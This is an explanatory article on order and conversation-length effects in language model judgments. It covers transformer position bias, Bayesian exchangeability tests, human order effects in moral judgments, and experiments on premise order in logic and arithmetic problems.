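# Order effects and conversation-length effects on language model judgments

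## What an order effect is, and when order should matter

Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer the same question differently when the same material is presented in a different order. Researchers call this an order effect. A model may solve a logic puzzle with the premises in one order and fail it in another, or prefer whichever of two essays comes first. Similar shifts appear when a user spreads the same content over several messages instead of one, and as a conversation grows longer. These shifts are a problem for anyone who relies on a model's judgment, particularly researchers who test models, because a score may depend partly on an arbitrary order. Human judgments also shift with order, and psychologists were studying this long before language models existed.

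### How a chat model produces an answer

Software splits text into tokens before a model processes it. Tokens may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. For Claude, a token is about 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model takes in the tokens as a sequence and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The model's context is all the text it can use when it produces a reply, and its context window is the most text it can take in.

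The model keeps no memory of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a program that uses Claude must by default send the full history of user messages and model replies with every request. A reply from three turns ago affects the next one only because its text is still in the context. The programmer can also write earlier replies by hand, and the model will continue from them. This lets a researcher change one earlier reply and keep everything else the same. A single-turn test puts all the content in one message, while a multi-turn test spreads it over several, with model replies in between.

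Picking a token usually involves chance, and the temperature setting controls how much. At high temperatures less probable tokens come up more often, and at 0 the software always takes the most probable one. Identical prompts can therefore get different answers, and a temperature of 0 does not entirely prevent this. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences came from changes in the load on the server. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a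 different order gives a slightly different sum. When Horace He fixed the order of additions, all 1,000 responses were identical. Some newer models do not offer a temperature setting. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists sampling parameters among the features Anthropic removed with Claude Sonnet 5.

A single changed answer is weak evidence of an order effect. If a model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 42% of the time. To show an order effect, a researcher has to compare how often each answer comes up under one order with how often it comes up under another.

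### Order effects and order invariance

The premises "if A then B", "if B then C" and "A" imply C, since A gives B and B gives C. They can be arranged in six different orders, and C follows in all of them. A model would show an order effect if, for example, it answered "yes" to "Does C follow?" 95% of the time with the premises in the order above, but 70% of the time with the order "if B then C", "A", "if A then B".

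A model without such effects is order invariant. Write E for the content, p for a way of rearranging it, and Pr(a | E) for the probability that the model gives answer a when the content is E. Order invariance then means

Pr(a | p(E)) = Pr(a | E)

for every answer a and every rearrangement p that leaves the correct answer unchanged. The condition on p is essential. *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025), which sets up the problem in much the same notation, limits its results to evidence whose order is meant to be a nuisance and leaves out tasks where the sequence is part of the meaning. Invariance is also a different thing from being right. A model that denies C under all six orders is perfectly invariant and wrong every time.

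Few models will satisfy the equation exactly, so it helps to measure the gap. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) swaps two observations and takes the total variation distance between the model's predictions before and after. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. When the only outcomes are "yes" and "no", it is the difference in the probability of "yes", which is 0.25 in the example with A, B and C.

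Statisticians call items exchangeable when their order carries no information. Formally, a sequence is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint probability. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) give an example in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. A company tests a headache drug on 100 patients, giving half the new drug and half ibuprofen, and records who is free of symptoms after four hours. The order of the patients in the file makes no difference.

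Falck and colleagues then tested a consequence of this. If a model predicts the next patient's outcome from the first 50, then generates some further patients and predicts again, its prediction should stay the same on average, because the generated patients add no information. In simple synthetic tests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, the predictions held steady over short runs of generated data in some settings but drifted over longer ones. Exchangeable predictions cannot drift in this way. All four models are old now, but the requirement applies to any model.

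Even unordered evidence has to go into a prompt in some order, so order effects are hard to avoid. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) recommends averaging a model's predictions over several orders, so that the result does not depend on a single arbitrary one. On 3,059 factual questions with 3 to 60 pieces of evidence each, averaging improved the predictions of a small Qwen model about ten times as much as those of a Llama model of similar size.

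Researchers rearrange or divide several sorts of content:

- The premises of a deduction, or the sentences of a word problem. A sentence that starts with "therefore" or "he" may lose its meaning when it moves, so the experimenter has to write sentences that can stand anywhere.
- Pieces of evidence, such as an alibi and a fingerprint, ahead of a verdict.
- Questions. In a conversation, changing their order also changes which of the model's own answers are already in the context when a given question comes up.
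- Answer options. The same answer here means the same content. If "Paris" moves from A to B, an order-invariant model that chose A now chooses B.
- The division into turns. Sharding means cutting one complete instruction into pieces and revealing one piece per turn. The pieces may stay in their original order throughout, in which case a change in the answers has to come from the turn boundaries, the model's replies in between or the added length.

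### When order carries information

A good answer should often depend on the order of the information. A user who writes "the meeting is on Tuesday" and then "sorry, I mixed that up, it's on Thursday" wants Thursday in the calendar. If the two days were swapped, the right entry would be Tuesday. Order can also change what a story implies about cause. "She took the pills and fell ill" suggests that the pills made her ill, but reversing the two events suggests that she took the pills to treat an illness.

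The order in which a speaker lists things can also signal their importance. If a manager lists the requirements for a job as "Python, German, Excel" and asks which one to drop, Excel is a sensible guess, because people tend to put what they care about first. Order matters to some degree even in fixed phrases. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) gives the example of "odds and ends", which conveys something "ends and odds" does not, though the two are logically equivalent.

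In other procedures, each question depends on the last answer. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) includes a comparison based on one such procedure. Oh and Gobet trained small models on records of people's choices in psychology experiments to predict what a participant would choose next. They then shuffled the participant's earlier trials in the context, 50 times for each prediction, and measured how much the prediction changed.

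In one experiment, 768 people saw sets of three objects and picked the odd one out. The experimenters drew each set independently, so the order of earlier sets carries no information about the next choice. In the other, 1,295 people chose between money now and money later. Each new offer depended on the previous reply, in a staircase procedure that closes in on the point where the person has no preference between the two. Shuffling the staircase creates a sequence that the procedure could never have produced. Shuffling barely changed the models' predictions in the odd-one-out task but did change them in the staircase task, which is the right result in both. One experiment of each kind is a small basis for a general claim about such models, but the design is worth copying.

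The test in all these cases is whether reordering the material would change the answer of a fully informed reader, meaning one who misses nothing in the text and knows how the material came to be in its order. That history matters because the same list can justify different answers depending on who or what ordered it. The first of three apartments on a friend's list may be the friend's favorite, but its position means nothing if a computer shuffled the list. A model that receives only the list can't tell which happened, so a slight lean toward the first apartment is hard to call a mistake. It is a mistake if the prompt states that the order is random. A model also has no excuse for letting the order of the premises affect its answer to "if A then B; if B then C; A", because no habit of speech connects that order with the truth of C.

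### Order effects in people

Primacy is the extra influence of what comes first, and recency is the extra influence of what comes last. People show order effects in many settings. A poll question about Bill Clinton changed the answers to the next question, which was about Al Gore, and the order of evidence can shift verdicts in criminal cases. Some of the most careful work examines the moral judgments of philosophers.

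Philosophers often argue from verdicts on imagined cases. When experiments showed that irrelevant details swayed ordinary people's verdicts, some philosophers replied that trained experts might be less easily swayed. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* discusses this reply as the "expertise defense". Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested it in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* and found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and in two comparison groups.

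Schwitzgebel and Cushman went back to look for conditions under which the order effect would shrink. For *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two cases, one after the other, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. In Push, someone saves the five by shoving a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. Some participants got a variant of Push with a trapdoor.

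Switch's average rating was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, while Push's barely changed (5.5 and 5.2). As a result, 24% of participants who saw Switch first gave the two cases the same rating, compared with 45% of those who saw Push first. The order effect was no smaller among philosophers than among other participants. Half the participants were told to reflect and to imagine variants of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order effect was the same size. Among professors who specialized in ethics, the share of equal ratings was 26% when Switch came first and 56% when Push came first. That difference was larger than among the other philosophers, but the gap between the two groups could be due to chance.

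This seems to be an error by the test of the fully informed reader. 77% of the philosophers already knew the trolley problem and the principle usually applied to it, so they had little to learn from the second case, yet their order effects were no smaller. Someone who rated Switch before thinking about Push, by contrast, could have a good reason to think again after reading Push. Schwitzgebel and Cushman leave open that somebody may find a rational reading of the results. The design also mixes the influence of reading the first case with that of having rated it, since a wish to stay consistent with the first rating would produce the same pattern. Conversations with a model mix the same two influences whenever its earlier verdicts stay in the context.

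In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also seemed to change which principles philosophers accepted. Of those who saw Switch first, 62% agreed that killing someone as a means is worse than killing as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. The effect was not detectable in 2015, when the figures were 59% and 62% respectively.

Human order effects also don't all run in the same direction. People judged Switch worse after Push, but *Think Before You Lie* (2026) cites a 1968 finding by Parducci that a bad deed often seems milder after a worse one. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found that the judgments of people who label data for AI systems also change with the order in which they see the items, so the human labels used to evaluate a model may themselves contain order effects.

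Whether models are more prone to order effects than people is still unsettled, according to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), but *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found a case where they were. It compared two models with about 600 people from an earlier experiment on judgments about men and women in various professions, in which some versions put the man first and others did not. Order had no significant effect on the people, but it accounted for roughly 12% of the variance in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers and 27% in GPT-4o's, after setting aside the variance due to other factors. The size of the effect differed a great deal between professions. Both models are well behind the current ones.

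The size of an effect can vary just as much within a single model. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) measured primacy in Google's Gemma 4 under ten conditions that differed in wording and prompt cues. The bias toward whatever came first was reliable, but about five times as strong in one condition as in another.

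## Why a transformer can answer differently when the same text is reordered

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, a long list of numbers that holds what the model has computed about that token so far, and every layer updates these vectors. Information passes between tokens only in a step called attention. For each token, the model computes a set of positive weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average information from other tokens' vectors. In "Maria dropped the glass because she slipped", the model may put most of the weight for "she" on "Maria". The weights depend on content, so attention can pick out a relevant token at almost any distance. The order of the tokens affects the output through other parts of the design.

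### What the causal mask hides

Chat models use a causal mask, a rule that lets each token draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. If a prompt gives the premises "if A then B", "if B then C" and "A", in that order, the model encodes the first premise with no information about the other two, and later text can't change the vectors for that premise. If "A" comes first instead, the model already has it when it encodes "if A then B", so the vectors for that premise can reflect that B holds. The last token of the prompt, where the model starts to predict its answer, can draw on all three premises in either order, but their vectors differ.

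In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters reading-comprehension questions with four answer options each. Accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them. With the passage at the end, the models did about as well as they did with no passage.

Ok and Lee's explanation is that when the passage comes last, the model encodes all the options before it reaches the passage. At the last token, it then has to compare the passage with option vectors that contain no information about the passage. Forgetting doesn't explain the gap, since the models could repeat the options at least as accurately in this order. Flan-T5 models, which read the whole prompt without a causal mask, had a gap of only 2.3 percentage points, and older BERT-type models had almost none. The BERT result is weak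 evidence by itself, because a model that guessed at random would also show no gap.

Experiments that change the inside of the masked models are more convincing. When Ok and Lee copied the option vectors from the passage-first run into the passage-last run, accuracy rose by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points. When they blocked the options from drawing on the passage in the passage-first order, accuracy dropped to 42.5%. That is well below the 54.5% of the passage-last order, where the mask imposes the same restriction, so part of the drop probably came from imposing an attention pattern that did not occur in training.

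The mask doesn't fully explain these results. It hides a final passage from all four options equally, but the gap was 22.4 points when the correct option was A and 9.9 points when it was D.

A simple way to get around the mask is to give the model the whole prompt twice, so that every token in the second copy can draw on all of the first. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tried this on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the models answered without reasoning first, repetition improved accuracy significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and reduced it significantly in none. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length didn't help, which rules out length as the cause. *PARTREP* (2026) reports that repeating only the tokens hardest to predict from the text before them kept most of the benefit in small models, including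 some from the Gemma 4 family.

Reasoning before answering has a similar effect, because the tokens a model writes come after the full prompt and can draw on all of it. Step-by-step reasoning shrank the gap that Ok and Lee measured from 14.7 points to 7.5, and in a larger Gemini model it reduced the gap by 83%. Repeating the prompt added little once the models reasoned. Leviathan and colleagues found 5 improvements, 1 loss and 22 comparisons with no clear difference. The mask probably hurts current models less than these older ones, at least when they reason at length.

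### Which positions have the most influence

The causal mask also favors early tokens, and this advantage grows with each layer. Suppose a text has three tokens, and each one spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, a third of the last token's vector comes from each of the three. After two layers, 61% comes from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from the third, because the vectors of the later tokens already contain part of the first.

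Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that as the number of layers grows, the share of every token's vector that comes from the first token approaches 100%, whatever the text is about. The proof assumes that the network consists only of attention, gets information about position only from the mask, and has weights limited in size so that no attention weight shrinks to zero.

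Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the exact profile for a network that spreads its attention evenly, as an untrained network does on average. The influence of a token here means how strongly a small change in its vector at the bottom of the network would change the last token's vector at the top. Write x for the token's relative position, from 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the end, and H for the number of layers. In a long text, the influence is

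(1/(H−1)!) (ln 1/x)^(H−1).

The average influence over the whole text is always 1. With one layer, every position has an influence of 1. With three layers, a token a fraction x of the way into the text has an influence of (ln(1/x))²/2. This is about 10.6 for a token 1% of the way in and about 0.24 for a token at the halfway point, so the earlier token has about 44 times as much influence.

This formula gives an influence of zero at the end of the text, which does not match a real model. It leaves out residual connections, which add each layer's output to a token's previous vector instead of replacing that vector. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) compares attention to mixing paints until they all turn the same color. Residual connections slow this mixing by adding some of each token's own content back after every round of attention.

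Chowdhury's full formula includes residual connections. If attention supplies a share α of each new vector, the last token carries a share (1−α)^H of its original content directly through H layers. With α = 0.5 and three layers, this gives the last token one eighth of all the influence. Including residual connections also reduces the advantage of a token 1% of the way through the text over one at the halfway point, from 44-fold to about 5-fold.

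The result is a lopsided U, with high influence at the start, low influence through the middle and a spike at the end. This resembles a well-known 2023 result that Chowdhury recounts. Liu and colleagues placed the document that answered a question at different points among other documents, and the GPT-3.5 and Claude models of the time did worst when that document was in the middle. Researchers still call this "lost in the middle", though the models tested are now far out of date.

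Chowdhury found the U-shape in a 24-layer Qwen2 model before any training, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between the formula and the measured influence, and it remained after training. The spike at the end is only one token wide in the formula but covered the last 10–15% of the text in the trained model, so most of that model's recency was learned. Chowdhury notes that influence in this sense doesn't directly measure how well a model retrieves information.

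Position encodings are the other main reason order matters. They give the model information about each token's position, often by changing attention weights according to distance. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from a token's attention score for every token of distance, and RoPE rotates the vectors used to compute the scores by an angle that depends on position. Wu and colleagues show that both can favor nearby tokens within a layer, while the causal mask shifts influence toward earlier tokens as layers accumulate. With an ALiBi penalty of m per token, the most influential token after t layers is about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back. For 24 layers and m = 0.1, that is 228 tokens back, so in a shorter prompt the beginning has the most influence. For m = 0.5, it is 37 tokens back.

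In large trained models, influence doesn't collapse onto the first token as the attention-only theorem would suggest. Wu and colleagues noted this mismatch but did not explain it. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace it to residual connections. They prove that the outcome depends on the share of each layer's output that comes from attention, added up over all the layers. Later tokens keep some influence if this total stays bounded as layers are added, but influence collapses onto the first token if the total grows without limit.

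An infinitely deep network with the same attention share in every layer would therefore collapse, however small that share was. Real models have a limited number of layers (28 to 80 in the ten that Herasimchyk and colleagues studied), and the measured shares are small enough to leave a broad profile of influence, often U-shaped. When they used those shares to predict where influence lies, their predictions were off by 9% of the text's length on average, compared with 62% for a theory with attention alone. They leave open how this profile relates to mistakes on actual tasks.

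Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, show that neither the mask nor residual connections make the U-shape inevitable on their own. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) found that, in short texts, recency bias grew steadily from layer to layer in three older models, while primacy bias was weak and faded. The mask alone would produce the opposite pattern.

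### What a Bayesian learner would do

Probability theory gives a standard for how a model should treat items whose order carries no information. A Bayesian learner estimating a coin's bias can start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, then update these probabilities after every toss. If 7 of the first 10 tosses are heads, the learner gives heads a probability of 8/12, or 2/3, on the next toss. The order of the tosses makes no difference, because only the counts enter the calculation. More generally, any Bayesian learner that treats its data as exchangeable must ignore their order.

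The test that Falck and colleagues ran, with predictions before and after some generated data, checks a consequence of this called the martingale property. Suppose the learner generates the 11th toss itself before predicting the 12th. With probability 2/3 it generates heads, and its estimate rises to 9/13. With probability 1/3 it generates tails, and the estimate falls to 8/13. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 2/3 again. In symbols, for any possible value z and any number of steps k,

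Pr(next item = z | data) = Pr(item k steps ahead = z | data).

Falck and colleagues compared the models' continuations with those of a Bayesian model. When given 50 coin tosses and generating 25 more, most models stayed within the expected range, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were written descriptions of patients, stating whether each had a symptom and a disease.

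The test doesn't reorder any text. The drift over longer runs may also come partly from small slips accumulating. If a model had a 1% chance of slipping at each step, 63% of 100-step runs would contain at least one slip. Falck and colleagues therefore removed outliers and relied mainly on shorter runs, so the failures in those runs are the better evidence.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, the source of the experiment on 3,059 factual questions, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models break the rule and ask how much error this adds. They prove that the average error from using one order equals the error that remains after averaging the predictions over all orders, plus the extra error caused by disagreement between the orders. For example, suppose the correct probability of heads is 50%, and a model says 80% under one order and 20% under the other. Its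 average is correct, but using either order alone adds about 0.32 bits of log loss, a standard penalty for misplaced probability.

The actual losses were much smaller. After 256 zeros and ones in a single order, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters lost 0.020 bits per prediction relative to the Bayesian answer. Averaged over orders, its distance from that answer was about 0.002 bits, though on a slightly different measure. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, shuffling the eight worked examples in the prompt typically moved the probability of the right answer by 1.6 percentage points and usually didn't change the model's top choice.

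The two papers are compatible. These models aren't exactly Bayesian, but on simple sequences they can come close, especially on average across orders. Someone who asks a question once gets the answer for only one order, which may be further from Bayesian than the average. We also can't infer much about verdicts on conflicting testimony from small losses on coin tosses, where a count is enough to determine the answer.

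Chlon and colleagues also looked for the source of the order effect in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They changed only the position numbers that feed the model's encodings, restarting the count at each example. Variation between orders fell about 21-fold, and the predictions became only slightly worse. On a task where the first example was the relevant one, the same change raised the average log loss from 0.12 to 0.66 because the model had lost information it needed.

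They also trained small transformers with and without position encodings and concluded that the encodings, not the architecture, cause order effects. That conclusion is too strong, because their small networks were order invariant by design without encodings. The comparison therefore doesn't test the effect of the causal mask, which clearly mattered in Ok and Lee's experiment. The mask may matter less for coin tosses because a zero in the list means the same thing whatever comes before it, whereas whether an answer option is right depends on the passage.

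### Different representations, same answer

In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) found that models that cope better with reordering tend to encode different orders of the same content less similarly. Each problem lists rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 among distractors such as F(5) = 9. The task is to find G(F(3)), which is −2 whatever the order of the rules. Tao tested sixteen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on 100 such problems in 50 orders, in three versions that differed in the number of steps and distractors.

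To measure how distinctly a model represents the orders, Tao averaged the vectors of all the tokens in each prompt and grouped the prompts by order. The permutation signal-to-noise ratio is the spread between the centers of these groups divided by the spread of the problems within each group. A high ratio means that a particular order changes the model's vectors in a recognizable way, whatever numbers the problem contains.

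More accurate models tended to have higher ratios. The rank correlations were 0.86 and 0.73 in the two versions with two-step problems and 0.62 in the three-step version. Larger models could do better on both measures for unrelated reasons, and controlling for size reduced the correlations to 0.82, 0.65 and 0.47. The last could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

A model can therefore keep track of the order it was given and still reach the right answer, so its answers can stay the same across orderings even if its internal representations don't. Keeping track might plausibly help, since a model has to find the rule for F before it can use the rule for G, but Tao's data can't establish this. The results are correlations across a small set of models, several of them closely related, on one kind of artificial problem. The ratio may also reflect superficial traces of position that play no part in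 the reasoning. Tao measured average accuracy, not how often an answer changed when the rules were reordered, so a model with a high score was not necessarily the most consistent.

### What training adds

A transformer's architecture gives it an initial bias toward certain positions, and training can strengthen or reverse that bias. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find the one item in a list that matched a query. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere in the training lists, the networks favored early positions, and adding layers strengthened this bias. They did not show a U-shaped pattern, in which performance is better at both ends than in the middle. When the match was always either first or last in the training data, networks with position encodings learned the U-shaped pattern, while a network with a causal mask and no position encodings learned to favor only the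 beginning.

Models may learn similar habits from ordinary text, since writers often put important things first or last. Differences between languages also point to training. According to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), one Qwen3 model performed almost evenly across positions in English but unevenly in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 were also more biased outside English. The mask and the encodings are the same in every language, so the amount and kind of training text seem a more likely cause. Translation can also change the number of tokens in a prompt, which might account for some of the difference.

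The role of post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is less clear. Ok and Lee compared nine models before and after post-training and found nearly the same gap between passage-first and passage-last prompts. But in coin-toss tests, Falck and colleagues found that GPT-3 followed the martingale property more closely than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they suggested post-training as a possible reason.

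Post-training could also introduce its own bias. It often uses a reward model, a second model that scores replies so that training can favor the better ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that strong reward models give higher scores to options in certain positions, and warns that they could pass this bias on to the models they help train. This is plausible, but the finding is about reward models, not the assistants trained with them.

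Several mechanisms push in different directions, so knowing that a model is a transformer isn't enough to predict which way an order effect will go. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Gemma 4 favored whatever came first. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025) compared models in five languages and found that Qwen favored late positions. It also found that the direction depended mostly on the model, with only minor differences between languages. Some recent models show hardly any preference. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, DeepSeek-V4 performed almost equally well across positions, even without reasoning.

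## The order of premises in logic and arithmetic problems

*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on the order of premises. The experiment tested OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo and Google's PaLM 2-L and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all of which are now far out of date. All four models did best when the premises came in the order a proof uses them.

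### If-then rules in and out of proof order

Each problem lists rules, then facts about someone called Alice, and the model has to determine whether another statement about her is true. The rules use nonsense words, as in "If fum, then wozz", and some have two or three conditions. The model has to write out its derivation and label each step as using a fact or a rule.

The statement follows from the premises in every problem, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% if only the answers counted. Chen and colleagues therefore scored the proofs, counting a reply as correct only if every step was valid and used rules and facts from the problem or facts already derived.

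Suppose the facts include A and the rules are

1. if A then B
2. if B then C
3. if C then D
4. if D then E

To prove E, a reader can apply the rules in a single pass down the list. Chen and colleagues call this the forward order. They measured how far other orders depart from it with Kendall's tau, a statistic that compares two orderings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in forward order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs.

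Four rules make six pairs. In the order 2, 1, 3, 4, only the pair of rules 1 and 2 is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. In the order 2, 4, 1, 3, three pairs are in forward order and three are reversed, so τ = 0. The forward order has τ = 1 and the fully reversed order has τ = −1.

Tau weights all pairs equally, so orders with the same value can differ in difficulty. The orders 4, 1, 2, 3 and 2, 4, 1, 3 both have τ = 0, but a reader going down the list reaches E in two passes with the first and three with the second. The fully reversed order takes four passes for a reader who works forward from the facts, but only one for a reader who starts at E and works back towards A.

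Chen and colleagues generated 200 problems for each proof length from 4 to 12 rules. They presented each one in five orders, with 0, 5 or 10 distracting rules that the proof doesn't need, which gives 27,000 prompts in all. These are the shares of correct proofs with 12 rules and no distractors:

| Model | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
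| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

With 200 problems per cell, chance could explain differences of a few points between the other orders, but not the larger advantage of the forward order. Of the two stronger models, PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the rules moved further from forward order. GPT-4-turbo usually did better with fully reversed rules than with shuffled ones, perhaps because it could work backwards from the conclusion.

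Shuffling the rules lowered accuracy much more in longer proofs. With 4 rules, GPT-4-turbo proved 99.0% of statements when the rules were in forward order and 98.8% when they were shuffled. With 12 rules, the figures were 96.5% and 80.8%. For the two weaker models, the gap appeared in shorter proofs, and on some problem sizes accuracy fell from over 65% to below 25%.

Distractors lowered accuracy and could also widen the gap between premise orders. With 12 useful rules and 5 distractors, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 80.5% in forward order to 49.5% at τ = 0.5. This was a drop of 31 points, compared with 20.5 points without distractors. With 10 distractors, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.0%.

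These results don't come from models missing information in the middle of a long prompt. The longest prompts had about 300 tokens. When Chen and colleagues placed the useful rules together at the beginning, middle or end of a list with 10 distractors, PaLM 2-L's accuracy on 8-rule proofs in forward order was 68%, 67% and 67%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that premise order affects models much more than it affects people. For people, they rely on a 1997 experiment by Girotto and colleagues, in which order had no significant effect on the simplest kind of if-then inference. The comparison is loose because that experiment varied the order of a rule and a fact, and people might also do worse on a shuffled list of 12 rules.

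### How the proofs went wrong

The models tended to use the rules in the order in which the prompt listed them. If a model has derived B and the next rule in the list is "if C then D", it should skip that rule and come back to it later. The models often applied it anyway, stating C as an established fact. Invented facts caused 8.5% of PaLM 2-L's proofs to fail when the rules were in forward order and 30.0% when they were in reverse order.

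A second kind of error was to answer that the statement could not be proved. GPT-4-turbo did this in 0.5% of cases in forward order and 10.5% at τ = 0.5, but never when the rules were fully reversed. This fits the idea that it could follow the rules in either direction but had trouble when they were shuffled.

The causal mask may make scattered premises harder to combine, but it doesn't fully explain the order effect. The facts in these prompts come after all the rules, so the model encodes every rule before seeing the facts, whatever order the rules are in. It can also use the whole prompt while it writes the proof. A habit learned from ordinary text, where writers tend to introduce premises as they need them, could produce the same errors. Chen and colleagues mention both model design and training data as possible causes but test neither.

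Order matters much less once the reasoning in a text is complete. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the lines of finished reasoning from three models and had each model state the final answer immediately. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, accuracy barely changed: one model stayed at 78.0% and the others moved by a point or less. The abstract reports a general loss of less than half a point, but on programming problems the losses were 2.5, 6.9 and 9.6 points. A mathematical answer is usually a single number that already appears in the reasoning, whereas a program is a sequence of lines that the model has to put in order.

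### Arithmetic word problems

Chen and colleagues also built R-GSM, a set of reordered problems from GSM8K, a well-known collection of grade-school word problems. They took problems of at least five sentences, left the final question in place, and rearranged the other sentences by hand, with small changes of wording where the grammar required it. The result is 220 pairs, each with an original and a reordered version that have the same answer. Every model did worse on the reordered versions:

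| Model | Original | Reordered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% |

This drop is probably larger than the average over all valid orders would be, because a program helped the annotators by trying alternative orders until it found one that made a model fail. The annotators could use that order if it preserved the answer. The search may also explain why the models solved more problems only in the original version than only in the reordered one. GPT-4-turbo's percentages imply that it solved 21 problems only in the original version and one only in the reordered version. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the numbers were 52 and 18.

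Some of the reordered problems are also harder to read. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills. After getting home, he spends half of the remaining bills, then triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. The text then adds that he lost 10 bills while getting home. The right answer is 240 bills, because the loss comes first. All four models failed, and the wrong solution that Chen and colleagues print subtracts the 10 bills at the end, for an answer of 290. The words "while getting home" make the order clear, so this is an error, but people usually tell events in the order they happened, and the reordered version does not.

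In another problem, a rink has 12 red cars, two fewer green cars than red, three times as many blue cars as green, and some yellow cars. The reordered version puts "The rink also has yellow cars" just before "They have 3 times the number of blue cars as they have green cars". GPT-4-turbo took the second sentence to be about yellow cars, left the blue cars out of its sum, and answered 53 instead of 23. Moving a sentence changed what "they" seemed to refer to. Part of the drop on R-GSM may therefore come from reading difficulties that the new order created, rather than from trouble ordering the steps of the calculation.

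### Reordering compared with rewording

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured the effects of order and wording separately. Their puzzles describe people standing in a line. In each premise, one person is in front of the next, and the question is whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. Each puzzle has between 4 and 1,024 people, and the names and premises come in random order.

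Every puzzle has a second version with the same answer. In this version some premises use the converse phrase, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and the names and premises are in a new random order. Comparing a model's answers to the two versions gives three shares:

- R, the share of pairs with both answers right
- D, the share with both answers wrong
- U, the share with exactly one right

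R, U and D add up to 1. Average accuracy is R + U/2, and the two answers agree in a fraction R + D of the pairs.

On puzzles with lines of 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original versions correctly, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. It got exactly one version right in 32.7% of pairs and neither in 10.5%.

Accuracy alone can hide such changes. Across all sizes, GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original puzzles and 72.0% on the second versions, but in 32.9% of pairs it answered only one of the two versions correctly. The overall scores were similar because losses on some puzzles offset gains on others.

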